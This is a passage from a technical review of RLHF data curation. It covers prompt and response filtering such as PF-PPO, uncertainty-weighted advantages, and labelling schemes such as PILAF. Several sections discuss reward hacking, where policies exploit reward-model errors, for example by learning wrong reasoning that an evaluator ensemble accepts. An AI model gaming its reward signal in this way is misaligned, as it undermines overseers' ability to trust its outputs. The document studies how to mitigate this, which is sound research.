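Suppose a developer has the five prompts below, three for writing and two for maths, scored on Pre-PPO's scale from 0 to 1. Pre-PPO normally keeps only the lowest-scoring 10%, but in this small example it removes every prompt that scores above the average for its domain. The reward model scores prompts from the chat collection consistently, but not those from the collection of complex tasks.

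| Prompt | Score | In the preference data? | Collection | Pre-PPO | Nemotron-Cascade | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a landlord about a broken heater | 0.9 | Yes | Chat | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Write a sonnet about the tide | 0.6 | No | Chat | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Write a story that follows eight rules | 0.6 | Yes | Complex tasks | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Solve a competition geometry problem | 0.2 | Yes | Complex tasks | Keep | Remove | Remove |
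| Work out a 15% tip | 0.6 | No | Chat | Remove | Remove | Keep |

Each rule removes a different set of prompts, and no prompt passes all three. The tip question and the sonnet both score 0.6, but Pre-PPO removes only the tip question, because 0.6 is above the maths average of 0.4 and below the writing average of 0.7. Without normalisation, Pre-PPO would compare every score with the overall average of 0.58 and keep only the geometry problem.

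The rules disagree because none measures how often the reward model misranks responses to a prompt. Pre-PPO uses the level of the score, Nemotron-Cascade uses familiarity and the availability of a better check, and Rufus-Air uses the results of training on a whole collection. If the reward model's only real fault is that it overrates flowery language, the sonnet is probably the most dangerous of the five prompts, yet two of the three rules keep it.

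### Which recipes include a random control

Filtering makes a dataset smaller and changes its mix of prompts, and either change can affect the result. A fair test therefore compares filtering with removing the same number of prompts at random. Lu and colleagues ran this test for SEAM, but none of the three recipes reports one.

| Method | Comparison reported | Same number removed at random? |
|---|---|---|
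| SEAM | The full dataset | Yes |
| Pre-PPO | The original prompts, all the new prompts, and the lowest-scoring 20% and 50% | No |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Early runs with unfamiliar or maths prompts | No |
| Rufus-Air | Other prompt sources, and the model before RLHF | No |

In Pre-PPO, keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. This alone doesn't prove that the ranking worked, because the original prompts make up two-thirds of the data at 10% but only 29% at 50%. Better evidence comes from the smaller model, which averaged 37.7 both with none of the new prompts and with all of them. A random 10% would therefore probably have given about the same score. The model did better with the selected 10%, which suggests that the choice of prompts was responsible for the improvement.

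The results for Nemotron-Cascade and Rufus-Air don't allow a similar estimate. HH-RLHF differs from HelpSteer3 in size, topic, response length and how well the reward model can score it. Comparing the chosen set with an equally large random sample of prompts from all the available sources would show whether the selection rule mattered.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) includes such a control, although its rewards came from checking answers rather than from a reward model. At each step, a filter chose 8 of 24 candidate prompts, favouring those the policy was likely to answer correctly about half the time. On two models, this improved on ordinary GRPO, while choosing 8 of the same 24 at random made no difference, so the gain came from which prompts the filter chose. But the filter helped only those two of the six models tested, so a recipe developed on one or two models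 may not generalise.

### Losing the prompts with most to teach

Reward models often score responses to difficult prompts unreliably, so removing the prompts they struggle with may also remove those from which the policy could learn most. *Beyond Correctness* notes that reward models that score each step of a solution often fail when a policy meets a difficult problem and writes a kind of response they have rarely seen.

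People have similar trouble. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference data, usually on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple's researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which prompts would get consistent judgements, then chose the most consistent prompts within each group of similar ones. Choosing the most consistent prompts overall could have eliminated whole topics. The new set improved human graders' overall satisfaction by 1.3–2.0% compared with an earlier prompt set, but the researchers don't report a random control either.

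The objection applies least to Pre-PPO, which keeps the harder prompts in every domain. It is most serious for Rufus-Air, whose last stage trains the policy only on short conversations. After that stage, the model still scored 53.0% on creative writing, compared with 60.3% for the official version of GLM-4.5-Air, which is built on the same base model. The choice of prompts may have contributed to this gap, but so may the reward model or the earlier stages, and RLHF raised the creative writing score by 14 points.

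Developers can answer part of the objection by training on the removed prompts in another stage, with rewards from a program that checks the answers. Wang and colleagues did this for maths and programming, and their 8B model improved from 72.8% to 80.1% on AIME25 across all the stages. RLHF itself seems to have helped, although its prompts contained no maths. In one experiment with the 72B reward model, AIME25 accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.0% during RLHF. The policy had learned to write less repetitively, which left more room for reasoning. So removing a subject from one stage doesn't necessarily make the policy worse at it.

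Shen, Liu and colleagues provide more direct support. On tasks scored by programs, performance improved throughout training. On tasks scored by a reward model, it improved until about step 2,800 when the model was given the correct answer, and until about step 2,100 when it was given only a reference chosen from the starting policy's responses. Restoring the maths and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had removed helped slightly. The damage had apparently come from tasks such as creative writing and role-play, where no correct answer was available. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes further and uses only prompts whose answers a program can check, so its training needs no reward model.

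But a response can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness*, using Claude as the judge, reports that in a sample of 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 26% of those with the right answer contained flawed reasoning. A program that checks only the final answer gives these responses full reward. Nor can a program check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. There may be no other stage for the subjective prompts on which Apple's graders disagreed, and if they are removed, the policy doesn't practise them during reinforcement learning.

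A better reward model may let developers restore some of these prompts. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA replaced the 72B reward model with a 235B model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. The RLHF stage is now also meant to improve maths and coding answers that no program can check. Its prompts come from HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena and a set of safety prompts, the same sources that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists for training its own reward model of this type. NVIDIA therefore still appears to prefer prompts familiar to the reward model, but to use a wider range of them.

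## Filtering and down-weighting responses

*Response filtering* keeps a prompt but trains the policy on only some of its responses to it. The filter runs during training, after the reward model has scored a batch of responses. Down-weighting, a milder version, keeps every response but shrinks the updates from those whose scores seem unreliable. Both methods require some way to tell which scores are reliable.

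### Policy Filtration for PPO

Zhang and colleagues use the rank of the score itself as that sign. Their method, Policy Filtration for PPO (PF-PPO), changes only how PPO collects its training data:

1. The policy writes $N$ responses to a prompt. In the code experiments, $N$ was 5.
2. The reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm ranks them from highest to lowest.
3. The filter draws responses at random according to a weight vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$, in which $w_i$ is the probability of drawing the response ranked $i$.
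4. PPO trains the policy and the critic on the drawn responses, as if they were the policy's ordinary output.

The researchers tested three weight vectors. *Best-of-N* always draws the top response. *Best-random* draws the top response half the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. *Best-worst* draws the top and bottom responses equally often. The table shows each vector applied to five Python functions with scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

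| Response | Score | No filter | Best-of-N | Best-random | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0.6 | 20% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| C | 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| D | 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| E | 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Average score in the training data | | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Best-random and best-worst kept two of every five responses on average. The reward model still scored all five, but the policy and critic processed 60% fewer responses during updates.

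### Why the researchers trusted extreme scores

The idea came from an experiment on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests. Zhang and colleagues had a fine-tuned policy write ten answers to each problem, grouped answers with similar scores and calculated the share of correct code in each group. Over ten repetitions, this share varied little for high and low scores but widely for moderate ones. The same pattern appeared on two other coding benchmarks and two sets of Chinese school maths problems. The researchers suggest that known solutions and obvious mistakes are easy to judge, while novel approaches are hard.

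Some of this pattern would appear even if the reward model were equally reliable at every score, because an average of right-or-wrong results varies most when about half the results are right. In groups of 50 answers, the standard error is 7 percentage points if half are correct and 3 if 95% are.

To choose a filter before training, the researchers used the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(t - \hat{t}\,)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(t)}.$$

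Here $t$ is the true score of a data point, $\hat{t}$ is the score that a straight line predicts from its reward, and the average and variance are over all the data points. An $R^2$ of 1 means the line predicts the true scores perfectly. $R^2$ on the starting policy's responses was 0.886 without a filter, 0.454 with best-of-N, 0.922 with best-random and 0.952 with best-worst. The order was the same for two policies saved later in training.

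These values look high partly because each data point was the average of a group of responses, which removes the variation within the group. Suppose a reward model gives equal numbers of responses scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each score is exactly the probability that the response is correct. With large groups, the averages lie on a straight line and $R^2$ is close to 1. For individual responses, which are either right or wrong, $R^2$ is 0.32.

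Filtering can also raise $R^2$ without avoiding any errors. If the filter in this example keeps only the responses scored 0.1 and 0.9, the individual $R^2$ doubles to 0.64, although the reward model was equally well calibrated at every score. $R^2$ rises because the remaining responses are further apart in quality. If the filter keeps only the responses scored 0.9, $R^2$ falls to 0.

### Results on code

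The experiments compared PF-PPO with two versions of ordinary PPO. PPO-S samples one response to each prompt. PPO-M samples five and trains on all of them, but uses a fifth as many prompts per iteration, so both versions train on the same number of responses. All models started from the same fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter code model. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

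| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| PPO-S | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO-M | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

PPO-M is a fairer baseline than PPO-S because, like PF-PPO, it samples several responses to each prompt. On HumanEval, best-random filtering beat PPO-S by 4.8 points, but PPO-M gained 2.1 of those points without filtering. On the LeetCode problems, PPO-M gained 4.6 of the 7.8 points.

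The remaining gains are small. Best-random solved about four more problems than PPO-M on HumanEval, three more on MBPP and five more on LeetCode. Best-worst solved only one more LeetCode problem than PPO-M. The researchers reported each method's best score from five passes through the prompts and gave no results for repeated training runs.

One of the other filters weights each response by $|r|^k$, where the reward $r$ lies between −1 and 1. With $k = 3$, a response with a reward of 0.9 counts 27 times as much as one with a reward of 0.3. With this filter, the policy solved 81.9% of HumanEval problems and had the best MBPP result, 76.5%.

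Across all 11 methods in that comparison, $R^2$ correlated with HumanEval accuracy at 0.80. Excluding best-of-N lowers the correlation to 0.47, so $R^2$ is more useful for ruling out a very bad filter than for choosing among reasonable ones. The comparison also gives best-random an $R^2$ of 0.841 instead of the earlier 0.922, although both figures are for the starting policy. The lower value would place best-random, the most accurate method on HumanEval, below PPO-M, whose $R^2$ is 0.886. PPO-M's HumanEval accuracy also differs between the two comparisons (80.2% and 80.8%). The paper doesn't explain either difference.

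### Why keeping only the best responses fails

Best-of-N gained only 1.6 points over the starting policy on HumanEval. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs bad responses for contrast. The next table uses the five functions to show how this happens, multiplying each response's share of the training data by its advantage. It assumes that the critic has learned the average score of the filtered data.

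| Response | No filter | Best-of-N | Best-random | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.20 |
| B | +0.02 | 0 | −0.006 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.019 | 0 |
| D | −0.02 | 0 | −0.031 | 0 |
| E | −0.08 | 0 | −0.069 | −0.20 |

Under best-of-N, the critic learns to predict a score of 0.9, so response A does no better than predicted and its advantage is zero. In practice, the best of five will score above 0.9 in some groups and below it in others. If the best response in a group scores 0.7, PPO makes it less likely, even though it is above the policy's average of 0.5. The updates depend on small differences between good responses, which is where $R^2$ was lowest.

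The critic's expectation matters more after filtering than in ordinary PPO. For any constant baseline $b$ on a prompt, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[r\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi\big] - b\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of responses after filtering. When the responses come straight from the policy, the last average is zero and the baseline doesn't affect the expected update. After filtering, it generally isn't zero, and a lower baseline pushes the policy harder to imitate whatever the filter kept.

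A developer can therefore filter the policy's updates but train the critic on every response. *EasyPPO* (2026) tested this with a different filter, which removes responses cut off for being too long. When these responses were also removed from the critic's data, the critic estimated the reward of completed responses only, so the policy had no direct incentive to finish its responses. Filtering only the policy's updates was the most stable of the three strategies compared.

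With best-of-N, this change would keep the baseline at 0.5 and give response A an advantage of +0.4. The policy would then imitate A and make B through E less likely, all by the same amount. Imitating top responses can work, however. BOND, which repeatedly trains a policy to match its own best-of-N output, reached 80.8% on HumanEval in Zhang and colleagues' tests, slightly more than PPO-M.

### Fewer reward errors or more contrast?

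Zhang and colleagues attribute PF-PPO's gains to more reliable rewards. Their training curves support this, because PF-PPO solved more HumanEval problems than PPO-M even though the two reached similar reward scores there. However, the filters also widen the spread of rewards among the responses used for training. In the five-function example, best-worst filtering raises the reward variance from 0.068 to 0.16, which could speed up learning even if every score were right.

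The researchers' maths experiments give one way to test this. They trained Qwen1.5-7B with a learned reward model, with a program that checked the final answer, and with a combination of the two. PPO-S was the only method they compared with best-random.

| Source of reward | Ape210K, PPO-S | Ape210K, best-random | CMATH, PPO-S | CMATH, best-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 84.1 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 95.1 |
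| Answer checker | 82.1 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Both | 83.9 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 94.2 |

Filtering improved the Ape210K result by 1.7 points even when the reward came from checking the answer. A checker can reward flawed reasoning, but it gives all correct answers the same reward, so a filter based on rewards can't pick out those with flawed reasoning. The filter can still change the balance of the data. If one of five answers is correct, best-random increases the correct answer's share of the training data from 20% to 50%.

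The maths experiments had no PPO-M baseline, so the gain may have come entirely from sampling five answers to each problem rather than from the filter. The answer checker's 0.4-point gain on CMATH is also well within the margin of error for a test of 1,700 problems.

The same limitation applies to a broader test on a model from ByteDance's Doubao family. Compared with PPO-S, PF-PPO improved accuracy by 2.3 points on logic, 1.9 on knowledge, 1.7 on instruction following, 1.6 on language understanding, 1.1 on maths and 1.0 on a set of complex tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on code and 0.1 on science and engineering problems. The code result is surprising, since code was the main success of the original experiments. The researchers treated any change above 0.5 points as significant, but this threshold is too low for some of the tests. With 775 knowledge questions, the 95% margin of error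 for the difference between the two models is about 5 points if their results are independent.

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* that contrast is a separate cause. Their method samples many responses and trains on the subset with the highest reward variance, which they prove always consists of some of the highest-scoring responses and some of the lowest. The rewards came from fixed rules, so there was no learned reward model that could misjudge the responses. GRPO with this selection reached ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast, and keeping only the highest-scoring responses did worse. But they measured speed in training time, so part of the benefit came from updates that took less compute.

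An independent comparison supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation. In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) added the two filters to GRPO and trained two Qwen3 models. The rewards came from ArmoRM for chat and from a program that checked the answers for maths. The chat results are average grades from 0 to 1, given by another language model, and the maths results are percentages of correct answers.

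| Method | Chat, 1.7B | Chat, 4B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.835 | 0.867 | 39.8 | 54.8 |
| Best-random | 0.856 | 0.877 | 38.3 | 54.4 |
| Best-worst | 0.840 | 0.866 | 38.8 | 53.0 |

Best-random did better than plain GRPO when the learned reward model supplied the reward, and slightly worse when the answer checker did. On chat, the smaller model got better grades but a lower ArmoRM score with best-random than with GRPO. This is what one would expect if the filter reduced overoptimisation. The differences are small, though, and the paper's main purpose was to promote a competing method.

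Both mechanisms probably contribute, and their importance may depend on the training algorithm. An experiment could separate them by training on the middle-ranked responses after stretching their scores to match the variance of the best and worst responses' scores. If contrast were the only cause, this would work as well as training on the best and worst responses.

### Weighting responses by uncertainty

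A moderate score may be reliable and an extreme one may be a guess, so rank is only a rough guide. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, estimate the uncertainty of each score and use it to adjust GRPO's advantages. The estimate requires responses that people or models have rated on a scale, not just preference pairs:

1. The reward model learns to predict quantiles of the rating. For the 90% quantile, the training loss makes an underestimate nine times as costly as an equally large overestimate, so the prediction settles where about 90% of ratings should fall below it.
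2. The median prediction becomes the response's score.
3. The quantiles divide the scale into bands. On held-out ratings, the researchers find how many neighbouring bands an interval needs in order to contain the true rating 90% of the time.
4. For a new response, the algorithm takes the narrowest interval with that number of bands. Its width, $\varphi_i$, measures the uncertainty.

Step 3 is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of an interval. The method then converts this width, $\varphi_i$, into a noise variance, $\sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2 = (\varphi_i / z)^2$, where $z$ is 1.645 for a 90% interval. For a normal distribution, the interval is $2z$ standard deviations wide, so this formula makes the variance four times too large.

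The method then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores. What remains is $\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2$, the part that is supposed to reflect real differences in quality. The new advantage is

$$\tilde{A}_i = \lambda_i\,\frac{r_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_{\text{noise},i}^2 / \sigma_{\text{signal}}^2},$$

where $\mu_G$ is still the ordinary mean of the group. The first factor, $\lambda_i$, is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

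In the researchers' example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. One of the four responses is concise and useful and scores 8.0. Another is long, repetitive and full of buzzwords, but scores 20.0. The group's mean score is 9.0, so GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66. The table assumes that the other two responses score 5.5 and 2.5, which fits these figures. The fifth column assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the repetitive response and 1 for the others. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 1 for all four.

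| Response | Score | GRPO advantage | First factor | New advantage | New advantage if all four scores seem reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 20.0 | +1.66 | 0.16 | +0.40 | +1.64 |
| Useful | 8.0 | −0.15 | 0.95 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Third | 5.5 | −0.53 | 0.95 | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | −0.98 | 0.95 | −1.44 | −0.97 |

The method greatly reduces the push towards the repetitive response, but that response still has the only positive advantage. The useful response is now penalised slightly more than before, because the repetitive response's uncertain score still raises the mean. If noisy scores also had less weight in the mean, the mean would fall from 9.0 to about 5.4, below the useful response's score.

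The formula's benefit is clearer when every score in a group is equally uncertain. In that case, it multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by $\sigma_{\text{signal}}$ divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores differ by little more than the noise, this factor is close to zero, so near-ties no longer produce full-sized updates.

Pan and colleagues calculated $R^2$ on individual responses to measure how well their reward model predicted ratings on the half of the test set where it was most certain.

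| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The uncertainty estimates identified more predictable ratings, although their lead over the best competing method was small. The abstract also reports less exploitation of the reward model and better-aligned policies, but the experiments don't include any policy training. The researchers leave a broader evaluation of online RLHF to future work.

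Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained policies with a related method on grid games and simulated robots rather than language. The method discounts an action's value when several value estimates disagree or when simulated annotators rate it inconsistently. It reduced reward exploitation by up to 93.6%. As the paper states, this approach assumes that the expected size of a reward error is limited by a function that rises with uncertainty.

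### When the reward model is confidently wrong

That assumption fails when a reward model gives a bad response a high score with a narrow interval. In the last column of the table for the four tips, the repetitive response's score of 20.0 seems as reliable as the others, so its advantage is +1.64, almost the same as under GRPO.

A reward model that learned from its raters to overrate faulty code can predict their ratings accurately and with little uncertainty. In conformal prediction, an interval that contains such a rating counts as correct, even though the rating is too high. The 90% guarantee also holds only for responses like those in the calibration data, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during training could make the estimates unreliable. Even without shift, a group of eight responses would include at least one rating outside its interval 57% of the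 time, if the misses were independent. The highest-scoring response is especially likely to have a score that is too high.

Policy Filtration can make a reward model's confident error more harmful. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a function that converts fractions to decimals should put repeating digits in parentheses. It combines two correct approaches in a way that misplaces the opening parenthesis, returning 0(.3) instead of 0.(3) for one third, but the reward model gave it a high score. If such a response ranks first among five, best-random and best-worst raise its share of the training data from 20% to 50%. The filter also strengthens a systematic error, such as a preference for long answers, when that error puts the same kind of response first on most prompts.

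In their chat experiment, Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors of this kind by giving the group's highest reward to some below-average responses and the lowest to some above-average ones. With 10% of responses corrupted, the final ArmoRM score fell by 0.0031 under GRPO, 0.0035 under best-random and 0.0042 under best-worst. The differences are small, but the score fell most under best-worst, the filter that relied most on extreme scores.

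Extreme scores may also be unreliable in ordinary training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimisation mainly to reward models that can't distinguish excellent responses from very good ones. This fits the HumanEval results, since a reward model may separate good code from bad but fail to rank the best solutions. As the policy improves, though, more of its responses fall into that top range, and even best-worst may compare two good answers.

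Using several reward models doesn't fully prevent a policy from exploiting their errors. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that groups of reward models reduced exploitation, especially when the models had been pretrained with different random seeds. Some exploits still worked because every model in the group made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained with several evaluators at first became more accurate on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With longer training, the evaluators' reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most evaluators accepted.

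Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes a shared error $c$ and an independent error of its own, $u$. The variance of the average score's error and the expected disagreement are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

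Disagreement between reward models does not include the error they share. With five models, a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, the average score has an error variance of 1.02, but the disagreement is 0.08. If the models share no error and each has an individual error variance of 1, the average has an error variance of 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. Discounting scores by disagreement would penalise the second group more heavily, although its average is far more accurate.

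They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this. If every reward model scores the faulty Python function 2.0 and the correct one 1.0, those scores are equally consistent with the first function being better. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the reward models, such as the results of running both functions on the list 3, 5, 5.

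## Correcting the reward model instead of removing data

Filtering is meant to keep a reward model's errors out of the policy's training, but it doesn't correct them. Developers can also update the reward model so that it judges the current policy's responses better, most directly by having people compare those responses. Other methods need few or no new labels but rely on more assumptions about where the errors are.

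### Fresh comparisons on the policy's responses

Fresh comparisons provide human judgements on the kind of responses the reward model now has to score. They move the training data to the current policy's distribution, which removes the cause of the errors in the unlimited-data argument. They can also expose loopholes the policy has found since the last round of labelling. But if labellers still don't run the code, they'll prefer the faulty Python function again.

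Developers can also keep much of their old data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that replacing half of the training pairs with pairs of the policy's own responses gave most of the on-policy accuracy gain of replacing them all, while accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed.

The main drawback is the time people must spend labeling. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has 161,000 training prompts. If people compared two responses to each prompt and took a minute per comparison, one round would take about 2,700 hours. The labels also become outdated as the policy changes.

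Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, ask which two responses people should compare. They work with DPO, in which the policy doubles as its own reward model:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A response has a high score if training has made it more likely. The usual practice is to sample both responses from the current policy. PILAF does this half the time. The other half, it samples one response from each of two altered policies,

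$$\pi^{\pm}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{\pm r_\theta(x, y)}.$$

The policy $\pi^+$ favours responses that training has already made more likely, and $\pi^-$ disfavours them. In the experiments $\beta$ was 0.1, so if training had made a response 1,000 times as likely, $\pi^+$ would double its odds relative to a response whose probability hadn't changed, and $\pi^-$ would halve them. The researchers apply the rule token by token, which requires running both the current policy and the reference policy.

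This rule makes sense because a label's information about the score gap is proportional to its variance. If people prefer the first response with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.20 when they differ by one point and 0.045 when they differ by three. Close pairs are therefore the most informative, provided the responses differ in ways that affect the reward model's parameters, since a label on two near-copies would provide little information about them.

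But the policy also needs correct scores for responses that are far apart. The exact version of PILAF therefore samples such pairs more often. Relative to ordinary sampling, a pair with a gap of $\Delta$ between its scores comes up in proportion to

$$2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta} = \frac{1}{\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}.$$

This overrepresents three-point gaps 5.5 times as much as ties, which offsets the lower information per label if the scores are right. Feng and colleagues prove that, apart from a second-order error, the preference loss then pushes the policy in a direction that increases the true objective. The result holds only approximately for the practical version, which drops some normalising factors.

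Their result about statistical efficiency also assumes that some parameter setting reproduces people's preferences exactly. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting does when they argue that more data from the starting policy may not help.

Feng and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labelled the pairs and evaluated the results. In one experiment it labelled responses to all the prompts before training resumed, and in the other it labelled a new batch at every step. The table shows the final reward, where higher is better, and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

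| How the pair was chosen | Reward, all labels first | KL | Reward, labels at every step | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Highest and lowest of eight by the policy's own score | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One sample each from the current and reference policies | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

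When labels were collected at every step, PILAF reached almost the same reward as ordinary sampling with less change to the policy. When all the labels were collected first, PILAF matched the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. If training uses each label once, a developer could collect 40% fewer labels. The computation needed to generate the response pairs would fall by only 10%, because each pair takes 1.5 times as much on average.

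These results don't show whether people could supply the labels PILAF needs. The Skywork model simulated preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, as the theory assumes, but a person who can't tell two close answers apart may choose the longer one out of habit. The experiments also had no separate reward model, so they don't measure how much PILAF would reduce mismatch in ordinary RLHF.

### Asking people only about conflicts

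Liu and colleagues save labels by asking about prompts on which the reward model and the policy conflict. For each prompt, they sample several responses from the policy and calculate

$$\text{PACS}(x, y) = \left| \frac{r_\theta(x, y) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi} \right|.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the rewards and log-likelihoods across the responses to that prompt. A response gets a high score if it ranks far above the others on one measure and far below them on the other.

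The algorithm also compares the two rankings of the whole group using Kendall's tau. This is the share of response pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. A prompt is selected if its tau is below one threshold and its average conflict score is above another. If the labelling budget is too small for all the selected responses, those with the highest average conflict have priority. The new labels are used to update the reward model, which then provides the rewards for training the policy with PPO.

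This differs from the augmentation guided by SEAM, which adds existing answers to similar questions, because people judge responses that the policy has written.

The method assumes that conflicts often reflect "shared ignorance", meaning that neither model has learned enough to judge the response. Liu and colleagues recognise that the reward model may instead be correcting the policy, but they can't separate the two cases automatically, so they send both to people. The Python example illustrates the method. With only two responses, the standardised values are always +1 and −1.

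| The policy writes more often | The reward model scores higher | Conflict score | Kendall's tau | Labels requested? | Effect of a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | Correct function | 0 | 1 | No | None needed |
| Faulty function | Correct function | 2 | −1 | Yes | Confirms the reward model |
| Correct function | Faulty function | 2 | −1 | Yes | Corrects the reward model |
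| Faulty function | Faulty function | 0 | 1 | No | Would have corrected the reward model |

When the reward model is right and the policy is wrong, the conflict is as large as it can be, even though ordinary reinforcement learning would fix the policy. In a real case from Liu and colleagues, the policy had a high probability of giving harmful advice on human trafficking, a category missing from its safety training. The reward model had learned about that category and correctly gave the advice a low score. A human label would mostly confirm what the reward model had already learned.

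The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. The researchers treat agreement as low risk because they assume a strong starting policy. But if the policy usually writes the faulty function and the reward model prefers it, training makes the mistake more common, and the method never requests feedback on it.

Response length also affects the score because the formula, unlike SEAM, doesn't divide the log-likelihood by length. A reward model that favours long responses will therefore conflict with the policy on many prompts. These conflicts could help uncover a length bias, but the score would also flag prompts on which the longer answers are better.

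The experiments used Pythia-6.9B as the policy and a reward model based on the smaller Pythia-1B. For the safety task, the researchers trained the two on mostly different categories of harm, so each had large gaps. Stronger reward models or GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the new labels. The table shows results with labels from the stronger reward models, which also graded the final policies. Lower scores are better for safety, and higher scores are better for helpfulness.

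| Conflict threshold | Safety, 1.4 | Safety, 1.5 | Safety, 1.6 | Helpfulness, 1.0 | Helpfulness, 1.2 | Helpfulness, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no new labels | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 | −2.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| Same number of labels, chosen at random | 2.27 | 2.29 | −0.64 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Labels chosen by conflict | 1.59 | 1.60 | −2.90 | 2.33 | 2.31 | 3.36 |

Using conflict to choose which responses to label always worked better than choosing at random. But at the highest thresholds, labelling randomly chosen responses produced 67% of the total improvement on safety and 59% on helpfulness, so most of the benefit came from labelling the policy's responses at all. Labels from GPT-4o gave similar final scores of −3.53 and 3.31, so the gains weren't just a result of using the same model as labeller and grader.

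Results improved at higher thresholds even though fewer responses were selected, and Liu and colleagues read this as evidence that sharp conflicts are especially useful. But results also improved as the random selections got smaller, when only their size had changed. Something else must explain part of the trend, perhaps overfitting to the larger sets of new labels or chance differences between runs.

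Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, choose responses differently. They train several versions of a reward model and save the responses the policy writes during PPO. They keep the half on which the versions disagree most, then keep the half of those that they estimate would have the most useful influence on training. People or GPT-4 rate the remaining quarter from 1 to 5. The researchers convert each rating to a value within the reward model's usual range and train the model to predict it.

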